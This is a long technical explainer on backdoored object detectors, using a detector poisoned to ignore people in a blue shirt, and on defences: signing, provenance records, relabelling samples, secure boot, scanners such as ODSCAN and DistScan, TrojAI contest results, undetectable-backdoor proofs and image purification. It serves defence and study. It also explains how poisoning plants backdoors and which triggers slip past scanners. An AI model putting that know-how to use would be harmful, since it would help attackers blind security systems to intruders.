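Suppose a supplier buys 20,000 labelled images from an outside firm. In 600 of them, somebody at that firm has left out the boxes around people in a certain blue shirt. The supplier suspects nothing and trains a detector, m, which scores well on the usual test images. The supplier then calculates the hash H(m) and signs it:

s = Sign(private key, H(m))

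The buyer downloads the model and the signature, calculates the hash of the downloaded file, and checks it:

Verify(public key, H(downloaded file), s) = valid

The check succeeds because the file is the one the supplier signed. Its weights are unchanged, so the model ignores people in the blue shirt, as it did on the supplier's computer. If someone had altered the file in transit, the check would have failed and the buyer would have rejected the model, even if the change had removed the backdoor.

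In this example, the signature confirms only which file the supplier signed. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) goes further and says that signing confirms that a model is exactly what its creators intended. That is wrong here, because the supplier intended to make a detector that finds everyone but signed one that does not.

The Ultralytics case is a real parallel. PyPI accepts attestations, which are signed statements linking a package to the source code and job that produced it. The first two altered releases had valid attestations even though they contained a cryptocurrency miner. Jocher described the attack as sophisticated and said it had bypassed PyPI's signing. Woodruff replied that the attacker had bypassed nothing. The project's own publishing job had produced the attestations, so they were accurate, and PyPI had verified them correctly.

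### Signed records of how a model was trained

A supplier can sign a training record as well as the finished model file. This record, often called provenance, can list the hashes of the images and labels, the version of the training software, the settings, and the hash of the resulting model. Google (2023) proposed protecting machine-learning models with Sigstore and SLSA, an existing framework for securing the software build process. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), treats model signing as a step towards tamper-proof records about models.

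Under the 2025 joint guidance, the owner signs the original training data, and anyone who changes it later signs the change. A database that allows new entries but no undetected edits keeps the history. Before each training run, the developer checks the database's certificate and, if the check fails, stops the run and audits the whole database. If somebody removed boxes from the images after the owner signed them, either the check would fail or the change would appear in the history under the signer's name.

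In the blue-shirt example, the boxes were already missing when the images arrived, so the images would pass the check. But once someone had discovered the backdoor, the supplier could use the record to trace it to the firm that delivered those 600 images and to find every other model trained on them.

A dishonest trainer can also sign a false record. The signature proves only who signed it, and a buyer usually can't check the record by repeating the training, because two honest runs seldom produce identical weights. The guidance recommends secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer that keep data unaltered during processing. A record produced by the enclave itself would be harder for the trainer to falsify, but the enclave would still process poisoned images.

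The guidance also suggests that buyers require a formal certificate stating that a supplier's systems are free of known compromised data. Such a certificate would not rule out undiscovered compromised data, so an honest supplier could have signed one for the blue-shirt detector.

Incomplete records still helped investigators of the Ultralytics attack. They used the attestations on the first two releases to trace the attack to the build job and its cache. The other two releases had no attestations, which pointed to a stolen token. PyPI expects installation tools to check for missing attestations eventually, and such a check would have exposed those two releases at once. In December 2024, however, only 9% of the 360 most-downloaded packages had attestations for their latest release, so a missing one was hardly suspicious.

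### Inventories of data and components

A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a program. Jamison (2026) reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its G7 partners had issued a version for AI by mid-May 2026. *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that this version adds models, datasets, performance indicators and AI-specific infrastructure to the ordinary list.

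An inventory helps a company respond after it discovers a problem, but does not keep backdoors out. If a security company with cameras at 300 sites learns that one labelling firm was dishonest, it can use a complete inventory to look up which detectors used that firm's images and which cameras run them, and replace those detectors the same day. Without an inventory, it has to ask each supplier and wait while the backdoor stays in place.

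The list has to include indirect components, or it would have missed Ultralytics in the ComfyUI add-ons. It also has to give exact versions. OSV's record lists all six releases from 8.3.41 to 8.3.46 as affected, including two that Schulz and colleagues found free of malicious code. A company that followed the record might have replaced a harmless version, but that is a small inconvenience compared with working out which ones were safe.

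### Having someone else label a sample

Hashes, signatures and inventories do not show whether the labels are correct. To check the labels, a buyer can have a second person draw boxes on a random sample of the images without seeing the original boxes, then compare the two sets. The second person should not work for the firm that drew the original boxes, because a dishonest firm could make both sets agree.

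The method is suited to detecting disappearance attacks that depend on missing boxes. In the T-shirt experiments, about 3% of the training images were altered, so a sample of 500 would contain about 15 of them. If the sample showed 1,000 people and careful workers overlook 1%, about 10 omissions would be honest mistakes. The total of 25 might look like slightly careless work, but 15 of the omitted people would be wearing the same blue shirt. The buyer therefore has to look at the disagreements themselves, because their number alone would reveal little.

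If an attack worked with fewer altered images, a larger sample would be needed to include one. When a share q of the images is altered, a random sample of n images contains at least one altered image with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If 0.1% of the images are altered, a 95% chance of including one requires a sample of about 3,000, and a single odd omission among that many images would be easy to dismiss.

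This check is well suited to the umbrella attack, which altered only the labels. It would miss some other kinds of poisoning that leave every label correct, because the second person would agree with all of them. It also wouldn't catch a trainer who adds images later or an attacker who replaces the finished model file.

When checking images for a banknote reader, a second person can easily confirm a note's denomination but often can't tell from the picture alone whether the note is genuine. To judge that, the buyer depends more on where the images came from. NCSC-NZ advises buyers to use reputable sources, and to quarantine and test outside data before moving it to their own systems.

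### Checking the model on the device

The camera or cash machine has to check the model file's signature again, because an attacker could replace the file on the device after someone checked it at the supplier's office. Many devices can do this with secure boot. The manufacturer stores a public key in a part of the chip that nobody can rewrite. When the device starts, the chip checks the signature on the first program, which checks the next, and so on up to the program that loads the detector. That program checks the model file's signature and loads the file only if the signature is valid.

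The operator may also want to use remote attestation to check what software and model a device has loaded. The operator sends the device a random number, and a protected chip signs that number together with the hashes of the loaded software and model. The operator then compares the hashes with the approved list. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing a reply recorded before the device was tampered with.

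The packaging check that stopped the attack on 34 Android apps was similar to secure boot but simpler, and it did not cover models stored outside the package. A device check has to cover the model wherever it is stored, and it should be repeated while the device is running because some attacks alter weights in memory after the file has loaded.

Protection also has to cover the code that prepares the picture, not just the weights. The attack on 320 apps targeted this code. A detector's settings are just as sensitive. If an attacker raised the score threshold from 0.5 to 0.95, a person whose box scores 0.93 would vanish from the output, but the hash of the model file would still be correct.

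## Scanning a detector for a backdoor before it is installed

A buyer can verify the signature on a model file and still install a detector that fails to detect people in a blue shirt. The buyer has to examine the model itself to find out whether the supplier signed a backdoored one. Researchers call this model scanning. The model's accuracy on ordinary images is little help, as Ma and colleagues found with the T-shirt backdoor. A scanner instead searches for an input change that would act as a trigger, or for side effects that a backdoor leaves in the model.

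### Searching for a trigger

The developers of Neural Cleanse, a scanning method from 2019, designed it for models that assign one label to a whole picture. Suppose a banknote reader has a backdoor that makes it read any marked note as 500 euros. To make a clean reader see "500" in pictures of other notes, someone would have to change a large part of each picture. With the backdoored reader, a change about the size of the mark is enough. Neural Cleanse looks for such shortcuts. For each label t, it searches for the smallest change δ that gives

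f(x + δ) = t, for nearly all clean images x

In a search called trigger inversion, the scanner starts with an arbitrary change, adds it to a set of clean images and calculates how to adjust each pixel of the change to raise the model's score for class t. It repeats this many times while keeping the change small. Training works in much the same way, but it adjusts the model's weights instead of the added change.

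The scanner then checks whether one label needs a much smaller change than the others. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) gives the rule, which uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the change sizes from their own median.

anomaly index = |smallest size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

An index above 2 counts as suspicious. Suppose the changes for six of the seven euro denominations have sizes of 900, 940, 980, 1,000, 1,030 and 1,050, and the change for the 500-euro note has a size of 150. The median is 980 and the MAD is 50, so the index for the 500-euro note is 830 / 74.1, or about 11. If its change had a size of 960 instead, the smallest change would be 900, with an index of only 1.3.

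The same paper states that a model with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to have a backdoor, but that does not follow from the rule. If the sizes in a clean model follow a bell curve, about 5% of them will be that far from the median by chance, and a scanner that checks seven labels has seven chances of a false alarm. The probability that a flagged model has a backdoor also depends on how common backdoors are.

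*Pick your Poison* (2023) reports two other weaknesses of Neural Cleanse. On two standard image collections, the method found a change with a high success rate for every class, including classes without a backdoor. In one case, the "trigger" it recovered for the class "airplane" looked like an airplane, which a clean model ought to recognise. The search can also settle on a poor solution and miss the small patches it is supposed to find.

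### Why detectors take longer to search

A detector produces many outputs for each picture. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) describes finding a trigger across so many outputs as nearly impossible without an insight that narrows the search.

For a model with 80 classes, Neural Cleanse runs 80 searches, one for each class. In a detector, a trigger may turn one class of object into one other class, which makes 80 × 79 = 6,320 pairs to try. For each pair, the scanner must also choose where to place the candidate trigger and which boxes it should affect. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that scanners designed for whole-picture models, including Neural Cleanse, took an average of 50 hours to scan one detector.

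Clean detectors can also appear to have backdoors, because a scanner can often compute an adversarial patch that fools them more than half the time. When a real backdoor responds only to one exact pattern, the scanner may recover an imperfect copy of that pattern that works 50% to 70% of the time. A patch that works 60% of the time could therefore come from a clean detector or a backdoored one.

### Django and ODSCAN

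In *Django*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) noticed that earlier methods treated every object as equally affected by the trigger. A detector may produce many overlapping candidate boxes around one pedestrian, and a trigger may change some of them far more than others. If the scanner gives them all equal weight, the boxes that barely respond steer the search away from the trigger. Django gives more weight to the vulnerable boxes and saves time by first identifying the labels most likely to be the attacker's target.

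Shen and colleagues tested their method on 168 models, covering three detector designs and two types of attack. They report accuracy up to 38% better than that of six other methods, with a tenth of the computation.

Several of the same researchers published ODSCAN in 2024. ODSCAN first uses a few clean images to choose the pairs of classes that an attack is most likely to connect, such as "cat" and "dog". It then places a candidate patch around the cats and adjusts it so that the detector labels them as dogs. The search targets all the boxes at first, but after a few steps it keeps only those with the highest scores for "dog", and it repeats this selection as it continues. It can also change the patch's shape, as long as the patch remains a polygon.

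To separate backdoors from ordinary adversarial patches, ODSCAN checks how many images the finished patch changes and how confident the detector is in the changed boxes. It takes a few hundred seconds per model. In its developers' tests on 304 clean and 290 backdoored detectors, covering four designs and six kinds of backdoor, it averaged 94% accuracy. Six methods adapted from whole-picture models averaged 61%, only slightly better than the 51% a scanner would get by calling every model clean.

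Both scanners need access to the model's weights. A company that trains its own detector or receives the model file has that access, but a shop that buys a sealed camera probably doesn't. The shop would have to ask the manufacturer for access or for an independent scan.

### The TrojAI contests

ODSCAN's test models came from TrojAI, a research programme of IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. The programme began in 2020 and ran a series of contests, called rounds, in which research teams tried to tell backdoored models from clean ones. Its final report, by Reese and colleagues, appeared in January 2026.

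The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests, and in each round it published a set of labelled training models and kept other models secret. Each team built its scanner with the public models and submitted the software. NIST ran it on the secret models, using machines without a network connection, so the team could not inspect those models or adjust the scanner during the test. About half of the programme's 19,264 models had backdoors. Some later rounds supplied only one clean and one backdoored model for training, to encourage scanners that needed little preparation.

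Two rounds covered object detectors, one in August 2022 with 144 secret test models and one in February 2023 with 185. The triggers were polygons, some with a texture, placed on an object or in the background. They could make the detector mislabel an object, move its box, add a false box or delete a real one. In one published example of box deletion, the detector misses a zebra with a patch on it but finds every other zebra in the photograph.

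NIST scored the scanners by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the first detector round, a customised version of ODSCAN had the best AUC, 0.96. In the second, ODSCAN itself had the best AUC, 0.93, and beat the next-best scanner by 21.4%.

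These are strong results on hidden models, but the AUC of 0.93 combines all kinds of backdoor. It does not show how often ODSCAN would detect one that makes a detector miss people, or how many clean models a buyer would have to reject to catch most of the backdoored ones.

The models were also easier to judge than models picked at random from the market would be. NIST's team made them as accurate as possible and as resistant to adversarial patterns as was reasonable, so that scanners would not flag ordinary faults as backdoors. False alarms were still a major problem throughout the programme. A supplier's detector with mediocre accuracy and no special protection against adversarial patterns would probably cause more of them.

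### Results on unfamiliar models

A buyer's detector will rarely resemble the models the scanner was tuned on. NIST tested how much this matters by running scanners from three early rounds on models from the other rounds. These models labelled whole images, so the results are only indirect evidence about scanners for detectors.

Most scanners did much worse on models from rounds other than their own. One team's scanners did well in the third round but poorly on models from the second and fourth. Another team's second-round scanners worked a little on third-round models and poorly on fourth-round ones. That team later improved, and some of its fourth-round scanners also did well on second-round models and reasonably well on third-round ones. Exposure to more kinds of model seems to have helped. Scanners also often did better on the public training models than on the secret ones.

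A scanner can be unreliable even on a design it was built to handle. In a September 2022 round for whole-picture models, one team's better scanners correctly classified 95% of models with the ResNet-50 design, but only 67% of those with MobileNetV2, a design for phones. The average accuracy across both designs would be a poor guide for a company that makes a cash-reading app.

Reese and colleagues also describe scanners that look for statistical oddities in the weights without running any images through the model. These scanners are fast and work best on small models when clean models are available for comparison. Scanning is easier when a supplier has adapted a public model, because the scanner can examine what the supplier changed. The scanners work much less well on large, complex models, where a backdoor's effect on the weights is too slight to stand out.

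### Triggers that are not small patches

Trigger inversion assumes that the trigger is small and looks much the same each time, which the TrojAI report lists among the method's limitations. The bear T-shirt is large and creases easily, so its appearance changes. The umbrella and *Phantom* backdoors respond to arrangements of objects, so they may have no single pattern for a scanner to recover.

ODSCAN's developers argue that patches are the right triggers to look for in detectors. A detector watches physical objects, and an attacker can stick a patch on an object but can't easily change the colours of a whole street. This argument is reasonable for filters and faint noise across the whole picture, but much less convincing for clothing and umbrellas, which are easy to bring into view and have already worked as triggers in front of a camera.

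ODSCAN might still find part of a large trigger. If a backdoored detector responded to the bear and a little of the blue cloth, a suitable polygon might reveal the backdoor. This is a guess, because none of the tests described here used a garment. An attacker who knows about trigger inversion can also train the backdoor to make such a search less likely to succeed.

How hard a trigger is to find depends on more than its size. Some models in the September 2022 round responded to a colour filter over the whole picture, and the scanners' accuracy fell by more than 20% on backdoored models without such a filter. Backdoors triggered by small polygons were therefore harder to detect in that round, although the scanners used different methods and some may not have searched for a trigger at all.

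For whole-picture models, researchers have tried to broaden the search to more kinds of trigger. Reese and colleagues describe one such method, UNICORN, whose recovered triggers worked 95.60% of the time on average across eight kinds of attack. This figure does not measure the share of backdoored models a buyer would catch.

### Counting raw predictions

*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, published in August 2026, describes DistScan, a method that checks a detector for a backdoor without searching for the trigger. DistScan runs the detector on clean images and counts the classes in its raw predictions, which are the candidate boxes before non-maximum suppression. In a clean detector, each class's share of these predictions should be close to its share of the training data. A backdoor can disturb those shares even when no trigger is in view.

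The scanner ignores predictions with scores below 0.0005 and counts the rest by class. Write P(c) for the share of class c in the predictions, Q(c) for its share in the training data and M(c) for the average of the two. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures the gap between them:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(c) ln[P(c)/M(c)] + ½ Σ Q(c) ln[Q(c)/M(c)]

The sums run over all classes. The result ranges from 0, when the shares are identical, to ln 2 (about 0.69), when they have no class in common. DistScan flags the model if the result is above a chosen threshold.

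Here is an invented example with three classes.

| Class | Training data | Clean detector | Backdoored detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 60% | 58% | 40% |
| Car | 30% | 31% | 45% |
| Bicycle | 10% | 11% | 15% |
| Divergence from training data | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.0201 |

The backdoored detector's divergence is about 80 times the clean one's. With a threshold of 0.01, DistScan would flag only the backdoored detector.

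The buyer needs the detector's raw predictions but not its weights. A finished camera normally discards those predictions. The buyer also needs some clean images and the number of objects of each class in the training data, and usually has to trust the supplier for those counts.

The choice of clean images also affects accuracy. DistScan uses whole photographs for a one-stage detector and cropped images of single objects for a two-stage one. When its developers used whole photographs with Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, average accuracy fell from about 96% to 68%.

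### How DistScan did in its test

DistScan's developers trained 288 YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN models on the PASCAL VOC and COCO photographs, 72 of them clean and 216 with backdoors. In the backdoored models, a single trigger made the detector miss every object, mislabel every object or fill the picture with false boxes.

The next table shows how many backdoored models each scanner caught, out of 18 in each case. The comparison method, from *Towards Robust Object Detection* (Zhang and Liang, 2024), checks for disagreement between the part of a two-stage detector that proposes regions and the part that classifies them. It can't scan YOLOv5, which is a one-stage detector.

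| Attack | Detector | DistScan, VOC | DistScan, COCO | Zhang and Liang, VOC | Zhang and Liang, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects disappear | YOLOv5 | 18 | 18 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Objects disappear | Faster R-CNN | 18 | 16 | 14 | 10 |
| Wrong labels | YOLOv5 | 18 | 15 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Wrong labels | Faster R-CNN | 15 | 18 | 16 | 15 |
| False boxes | YOLOv5 | 18 | 18 | not applicable | not applicable |
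| False boxes | Faster R-CNN | 17 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

DistScan caught 204 of the 216 backdoored models and raised one false alarm. Its accuracy, averaged over the 12 combinations of attack, detector and collection, was 96.99%. Zhang and Liang's method wrongly flagged 12 of 18 clean models in one combination. ODSCAN caught none of the backdoored models because it is designed to find a local patch that turns one class into another, and these attacks had no such pair of classes. DistScan's developers add that ODSCAN looks for a patch of a single colour, so a chessboard pattern defeats it. The result shows that ODSCAN doesn't work on whole-scene attacks, but it doesn't contradict ODSCAN's good scores on the TrojAI models.

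The 96.99% is probably better than a buyer would get, because the developers chose each threshold to give the highest accuracy on the models they were testing. They also seem to have used different thresholds for different attacks, because the same 18 clean YOLOv5 models trained on COCO served as the comparison for all three attacks, but one of them set off a false alarm only in the disappearance test. A buyer doesn't know which attack to expect and so can't adjust the threshold to suit it.

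The developers also tested setting the threshold using only clean models. This is closer to a buyer's situation, but the buyer would still need several trustworthy models of the same design.

The cut-off for weak predictions is another sensitive setting. In the developers' tests, raising it from 0.0005 to 0.001 reduced average accuracy for Faster R-CNN on COCO from 95% to 68% but made no difference on VOC. A buyer with a new detector and different training data wouldn't know in advance which cut-off to use.

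The false alarm rate is also uncertain because there were only 18 clean models. Most combinations had no false alarms, but even if the threshold had been fixed beforehand, 0 out of 18 would be compatible with an actual false alarm rate of up to about 15%, at 95% confidence.

### Clothing triggers

The backdoors in this test were far more destructive than the T-shirt, which hides only its wearer. The developers kept a backdoored model only if its mAP50 was above 0.6 on ordinary images and below 0.05 with the trigger in view, which means the trigger made detection fail almost completely.

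A backdoor for a single garment may disturb the class shares much less. Suppose it lowers the share of people in the three-class example from 60% to 59%, and the shares of the other two classes rise proportionally. The divergence is then 0.00005, which is smaller than the clean detector's 0.0002. DistScan could not flag that model without also flagging the clean one.

A second test was somewhat closer to the T-shirt case. It added 360 models, the *BadDet* attacks (including one that hides objects of a chosen class) and two more detector designs, YOLOv8 and DETR. DistScan's average AUC was 0.87, compared with 0.73 for Zhang and Liang's method and 0.58 for ODSCAN. The developers found that the object-hiding attack lowered the share of the class it targeted.

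An AUC of 0.87 is useful, but it means that when a clean model and a backdoored one are picked at random, the clean one looks more suspicious about one time in eight. The attack in this test taught the detector to ignore objects with an added pattern, so the result may not carry over to a trigger that is an ordinary garment. It is not known whether DistScan would detect the T-shirt backdoor, but Ma and colleagues have published their images and videos, so researchers could train a set of detectors with that backdoor and find out.

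### Why most flags would be false alarms

About half the models in TrojAI had backdoors, but a buyer would expect far fewer. Suppose 1 model in 1,000 is backdoored, and a scanner catches 97% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 3% of clean ones. These rates are assumptions for the sake of the example, and nobody knows the true share of backdoored models. Among 100,000 models, the scanner would give these results:

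| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 97 | 2,997 | 3,094 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 96,903 | 96,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 97 of the 3,094 flagged models have a backdoor, or about 3%. The same calculation as a formula is

Pr(backdoor | flag) = (0.97 × 0.001) / (0.97 × 0.001 + 0.03 × 0.999) ≈ 0.031

In a contest where half the models are backdoored, 97% of this scanner's flags would be correct, but if 1 model in 100 were backdoored, only about 25% of its flags would be correct. The same flag is therefore more credible when the model comes from a supplier with a suspicious history.

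If 1 model in 1,000 is backdoored, a scanner's false alarm rate would have to be about 0.1% for half of its flags to be correct. To demonstrate a rate that low, its developers would have to run it on about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. DistScan's main test used 72 clean models.

The scan is still useful when it finds nothing. In the table, the risk that an unflagged model has a backdoor falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 32,000. This assumes that the scanner catches 97% of backdoors. If it caught only half of all clothing backdoors, and those were the only kind in circulation, the risk would fall only to about 1 in 1,900. A clean result can't rule out a backdoor, since researchers have proved that some are impossible to detect in practice.

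### What to do after a flag

With odds like these, a flag is a good reason to delay installation but not to accuse the supplier. The buyer should keep the flagged file and record its hash, so that all investigators examine the same model. Repeating the scan with other clean images would show whether the result depended on the images used.

A second scanner that works differently can then remove many false alarms. If it had the same 97% and 3% rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first scanner's, about half the models flagged by both would be backdoored. In practice, the same fault in a clean model could mislead both scanners, so the share would probably be lower.

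If the scanner recovers a trigger, the buyer can compare its effect on the flagged model and on an untouched one, which helps tell a backdoor from an adversarial patch. For a person detector, the buyer should also print the pattern and film someone carrying it.

DistScan's counts show which classes the detector predicts too often or too rarely, but the method doesn't recover a trigger. If the detector predicts too few people, the buyer can have someone else recheck the boxes around people in a sample of the training images. The supplier should also explain any late additions to the training data, since a new batch of car photographs could shift the counts without any attack.

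Sometimes the investigation will find a real weakness that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues call these "natural Trojans" and give the example of a model that has learned to associate cows with grass. An intruder could exploit such a weakness too. If a printed pattern reliably hides people from a detector, the buyer shouldn't install the detector, whatever the cause.

If the supplier can't explain the flag, replacing the model is safer than trying to repair it. Reese and colleagues consider completely removing a backdoor an unsolved problem, and a repair can also make a clean model less accurate. The replacement should come from another supplier or from fresh training on checked data, because retraining on the same images could restore the backdoor. If other sites already use the flagged model, the buyer should find them in the inventory and put guards or a different kind of sensor there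 until the replacement arrives.

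## Safeguards that do not depend on finding the trigger

A scanner may miss a backdoor in a detector, and better scanners cannot entirely solve this problem. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that an attacker can build backdoors that no practical test will find. A buyer therefore also needs safeguards that work even if nobody knows what the trigger is or whether one exists.

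### What "undetectable" means

The paper's example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it work out how to get any application approved with a tiny change, such as different last digits in the amount requested. It could sell this service to applicants.

Let f be an honestly trained model, g a backdoored one, and D any test that a buyer could run in a reasonable time. The backdoor is undetectable if

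Pr[D(g) = "backdoor"] ≈ Pr[D(f) = "backdoor"]

The two probabilities must be so close that nobody could make use of the difference. A test that flagged 90% of these backdoored models would also flag about 90% of honestly trained ones. Someone with unlimited computing power might still tell the two kinds of model apart, so the proofs rely on problems that cryptographers believe no real computer can solve.

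The paper proves two versions of the result, which differ in what the tester can see.

| | Black-box version | White-box version |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester can see | Only the model's answers | Weights, structure and training data |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice or sparse-pattern problems are hard |
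| Can others reuse a trigger they have seen? | No | Yes |

The black-box version uses digital signatures, which are also used to protect model files. The attacker adds a check to the model that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the model's answer. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so a tester without the key cannot find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ.

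Suppose a random guess has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being valid. A tester who tried a billion inputs a second for 10 billion years would have about a one in a trillion chance of setting off the backdoor.

This version assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, exist. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. This version is not designed to hide the signature check from someone who opens the model file. That person might notice something odd in the model, but could not make it misbehave.

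In the white-box version, the tester can examine everything and still cannot tell whether the network has a backdoor. The proof covers networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker runs the normal training procedure on the correct data but takes the random numbers from a doctored source. For one kind of network, the tester would have to solve a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, to distinguish the doctored numbers from ordinary random numbers. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on similar problems. For the other kind, the tester would have to find a faint pattern that involves only a few of many noisy variables.

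The model could still have this backdoor even if the trainer proved to the buyer that it had run the agreed procedure on the agreed data. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, or the buyer would have to supply them.

### What the theorem leaves open for person detectors

Both versions apply to models that give one of two answers. The black-box method would probably extend to a detector, since a check that can override a label could presumably also delete a bounding box. The white-box proof is much further from practice, because person detectors have many layers and training adjusts nearly all of them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call this version a proof of concept and leave open whether it extends to other training methods.

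The triggers also differ from a T-shirt because they are small, exact changes to the numbers that the model receives. An applicant could type such changes into a loan form, but someone in front of a camera cannot set individual pixels, and blur or a change in the light could make a signature invalid. The paper mentions a variant that tolerates some noise but includes no test with a camera.

The theorem rules out a scanner that is guaranteed to find every backdoor in every model, but it does not show that the T-shirt backdoor is undetectable. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues think that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because statistical methods can already find traces of some of them.

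### Retraining as a remedy

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that training a model a little more on clean data can leave a hidden backdoor fully intact. An attacker can convert any network into one of similar size that gives identical answers but does not change under the usual training method. A buyer would notice this when trying to teach the model something new, because it would learn nothing.

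Retraining on clean photographs weakens ordinary backdoors in detectors, but by very different amounts. Chan and colleagues backdoored two detectors on COCO photographs, then retrained them on clean PASCAL VOC photographs. The success rate of the mislabelling attack fell from 62.8% to 18.1% on Faster R-CNN and from 59.4% to 17.6% on YOLOv3. The success rate of the disappearance attack fell only from 80.0% to 63.0% on Faster R-CNN and from 57.4% to 50.9% on YOLOv3. The comparison is rough because the figures before and after retraining come from different photographs, but retraining clearly did less against disappearance, the attack that matters most to a guard.

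Dunnett and colleagues tested two forms of retraining against mislabelling backdoors and found that a serious threat remained in all but one case. They left several other remedies for later work, including pruning, which removes parts of the network that ordinary images hardly activate.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a buyer might remove even an undetectable backdoor without ever running the suspect model on the suspect input. The paper compares this to washing hands, which people do without first checking for germs and which does no harm if there are none.

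Suppose a model estimates taxi fares, and the true fare is 3 euros plus 2 euros per kilometre. The model is right almost everywhere, but an attacker has made it answer zero for a trip of exactly 5 kilometres. To find the fare for that trip, the buyer asks the model about two other distances and gets 5 euros for 1 kilometre and 9 euros for 3 kilometres. A straight line through those answers gives 13 euros for 5 kilometres, which is correct. In case one of the answers is wrong too, the buyer repeats this with other randomly chosen distances and takes the median of the results.

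This works because the buyer knows that fares follow a straight line. The general result needs three conditions:

- The model must be accurate on average, which the buyer can check with a modest number of examples.
- The buyer must know how ordinary inputs are distributed. The main results assume that they are spread evenly over a known range.
- The correct answers must nearly follow a simple kind of rule. The paper covers linear rules, polynomials and a class called Fourier-heavy functions, which includes rules that depend on only a few of the inputs.

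For Fourier-heavy functions, the buyer can produce a whole clean model. The method uses the suspect model only to identify which input patterns matter, then uses clean data to calculate how much each one matters. For the other rules, the method cleans one answer at a time. In each case, the buyer gets essentially the same result whether or not the original model had a backdoor.

Person detection is not known to meet these conditions. Whether a picture contains a person is not a nearly linear function of its pixels, and street scenes look nothing like evenly distributed random pixels. The basic linear method also magnifies errors in proportion to the number of input values. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels has about 1.2 million values, so the model's own error would have to be almost 25 million times smaller than the error the buyer could accept. A later method in the same paper reduces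 the magnification, but only if errors in the true labels are not malicious.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models. They assume that the attacker can choose the input, which does fit a guarded building, where an intruder chooses what to wear.

The 2022 paper had proposed a simpler remedy, averaging the model's answers over several slightly noisy copies of the input. This protects only against triggers smaller than the added noise. A slightly noisy photograph still shows the T-shirt, and enough noise to hide the shirt would probably hide its wearer too.

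### Checking each image for signs of a trigger

Other safeguards work while the detector is running. Chan and colleagues proposed one called Detector Cleanse, which mixes pieces of clean images into a small part of each predicted box and measures how the detector's class scores change. The scores should vary with the added pieces in an ordinary box, but the attacker's class should keep the highest score in a box that a trigger has mislabelled.

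The method measures this with entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is low when one class dominates. Scores of 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02 give an entropy of about 0.20, while scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give about 1.09. Unusually low entropy suggests a mislabelled or invented object. Unusually high entropy suggests a disappearance attack, because the trigger cancels the features of a person and leaves no class with a high score.

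That makes disappearance harder to recognise. In experiments by Chan and colleagues, the raw output still contained boxes for the hidden objects, but their average scores were below 0.22, compared with more than 0.75 without the trigger. A person who is far away or half behind a wall may also score low, so a check that reacted to every low-scoring box would presumably raise many false alarms.

Detector Cleanse also assumes a small trigger that works the same way whatever surrounds it. Still, it addressed a gap left by an older check designed for models that classify whole pictures. When Chan and colleagues adapted that check, it let through at least 30% of triggered images while rejecting 5% of clean ones.

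*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* describes TRACE, a check that blends different backgrounds into the picture. An object with a trigger keeps an unusually steady detection score as the background changes, while a normal object's score varies. Some objects without triggers also have steady scores because the network has learned them too well, so TRACE has to distinguish them from objects with triggers.

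If one of these checks flags a frame, it still doesn't identify what is in the frame. A guard could look at it, but a self-driving car has to respond immediately, and discarding the frame would leave the car without an image to act on.

### Repairing the image before detection

*ODPure*, published in September 2026, tries to give the detector a usable picture instead. It treats every image as if it might contain a trigger, in four steps:

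1. It makes 45 damaged copies of the image, using 15 kinds of damage such as blur, noise and artificial snow, each at three strengths.
2. An image-restoration model, which has learned from other photographs what natural scenes look like, repairs each copy.
3. The detector runs on all 45 repaired copies.
4. The software groups boxes of the same class that lie close together. It drops groups of fewer than about ten boxes and keeps the highest-scoring box from each of the others.

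The idea is that different kinds of image damage make a real object harder to recognize by roughly the same amount, while a trigger still works after some kinds but not others. The restoration model should then bring back the person but not the trigger, because the trigger does not resemble anything in the model's training photographs.

ODPure's most impressive result is against a mislabelling attack on YOLOv5. When the COCO photographs contained the trigger, the detector's mAP was 0.4%. ODPure raised it to 52.0%, close to the 52.8% of a clean detector, and cut the attack success rate from 94.6% to 1.5%. Against attacks that create false boxes, it cut the success rate to zero in all four main tests.

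It was less effective against disappearance attacks. The next table gives attack success rates before and after the defence for two triggers, a chessboard pattern and a picture of a Poké Ball.

| Photographs | Detector | Chessboard, before | Chessboard, after | Poké Ball, before | Poké Ball, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | YOLOv5 | 96.5% | 20.8% | 98.5% | 35.1% |
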